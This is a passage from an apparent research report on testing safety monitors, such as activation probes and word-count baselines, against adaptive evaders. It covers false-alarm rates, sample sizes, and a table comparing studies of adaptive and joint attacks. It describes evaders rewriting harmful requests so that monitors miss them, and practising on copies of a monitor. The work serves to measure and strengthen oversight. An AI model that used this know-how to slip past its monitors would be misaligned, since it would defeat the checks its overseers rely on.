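or 40.1 percent. For twenty messages it is 64.2 percent. If the checks aren't independent, the figure for ten messages could be anywhere from 5 to 50 percent. Messages in one conversation tend to resemble each other, so their false alarms probably overlap and the true figure is likely to be below 40.1 percent. To avoid guessing, the team can give each conversation the score of its highest-scoring message and set the threshold on whole conversations. It then needs 59 harmless conversations for a 5 percent limit, however many messages they contain.

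Repeated attempts also raise an evader's risk of being caught. If a monitor has an independent 20 percent chance of catching each attempt, it has an 89 percent chance of catching at least one of ten. But an evader who practises on a copy of the monitor avoids this risk, so the experiment should count practice attempts separately from attempts on the live service.

### How many attacked cases the test needs

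Suppose the team wants to know whether the probe's marginal detection falls from 30 percent when evaders target only the baseline to 10 percent when they target both. The usual approximation for the number of cases in each group is

n = [1.96 √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is 0.1, p₂ is 0.3 and p is their average, 0.2. The number 1.96 corresponds to a 5 percent chance of finding a difference when there is none, and 0.84 to an 80 percent chance (the power) of finding a real one of this size. The result is 61.5, so the team needs 62 cases per group. Telling 10 percent from 20 percent would take 199.

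The 62 cases must all keep the harm and be missed by the baseline. If 70 percent of rewritten requests keep the harm and the baseline misses 90 percent of those, the team needs to start with 99 requests to get 62. In the group that targets only the probe, the baseline might miss just 10 percent of the harmful requests, and the team would need 886. For that group, it would be more practical to report how many requests the probe catches.

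*BASIS* (2026), which describes a defence against planted instructions, uses 50 attacks per condition and calls this common practice because each attack takes so much computation. This sample size gives about a 71 percent chance of detecting a fall from 30 to 10 percent.

Ten rewordings of the same request provide less information than ten independent cases because their results are correlated. If a team rewrites each of 20 requests ten times, and the results for the same request have a correlation of 0.5, the 200 rewordings provide about as much information as 36 independent cases.

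### What existing studies cover

The red team in the test by Soopal and colleagues was close to the group that targets only the baseline, but it changed the model rather than the text of a request. Blandfort and Graham targeted only the probe that McKenzie and colleagues built for high-stakes conversations, and ran their attack over several rounds with feedback after each.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues had red-teamers spend more than 1,700 hours attacking a system that combined a probe with a text classifier and flagged 0.05 percent of real traffic. None found a method that consistently obtained highly detailed answers to all the target questions. The system did better than every earlier one the researchers had tested, including one without probes. However, the text classifier was a fine-tuned language model, so this doesn't show what a probe would add to a simple baseline such as a word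 count.

The table compares the designs of the main studies.

| Study | Tie with a surface baseline | Adaptive attack | Joint attack | Fixed false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kleinberg and colleagues | No | On word counts only | No | No |
| Aremu and colleagues | No surface baseline | On each monitor separately | No | Yes, 1% |
| Kramár and colleagues | No surface baseline | No feedback from monitors | No | No |
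| Taylor and colleagues | No | On methods that read only text | No | No |
| *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* | On AUROC only | No | No | Yes, 5% and 10% |
| Soopal and colleagues | No | On surface cues only | No | No |
| Cunningham, Wei and colleagues | No surface baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes, by share of traffic flagged |
| *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* | No surface baseline | Yes | Yes | No |

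No study in the table reports a tie on all four measures. The only one with a partial tie includes no adaptive attack, and the two with joint attacks include no surface baseline. So none of them has the combination the chat team needs, although researchers have already used each part of the method.

The high-stakes benchmark would be a practical place to start because Gao has already measured a word-based baseline and a probe on it. Researchers could apply Blandfort and Graham's attack to the baseline and to the pair, and check that the resulting conversations are still high-stakes. The two monitors aren't redundant at the 5 percent budget, so the researchers would first have to find a closer match or establish that the pair ties at 10 percent.
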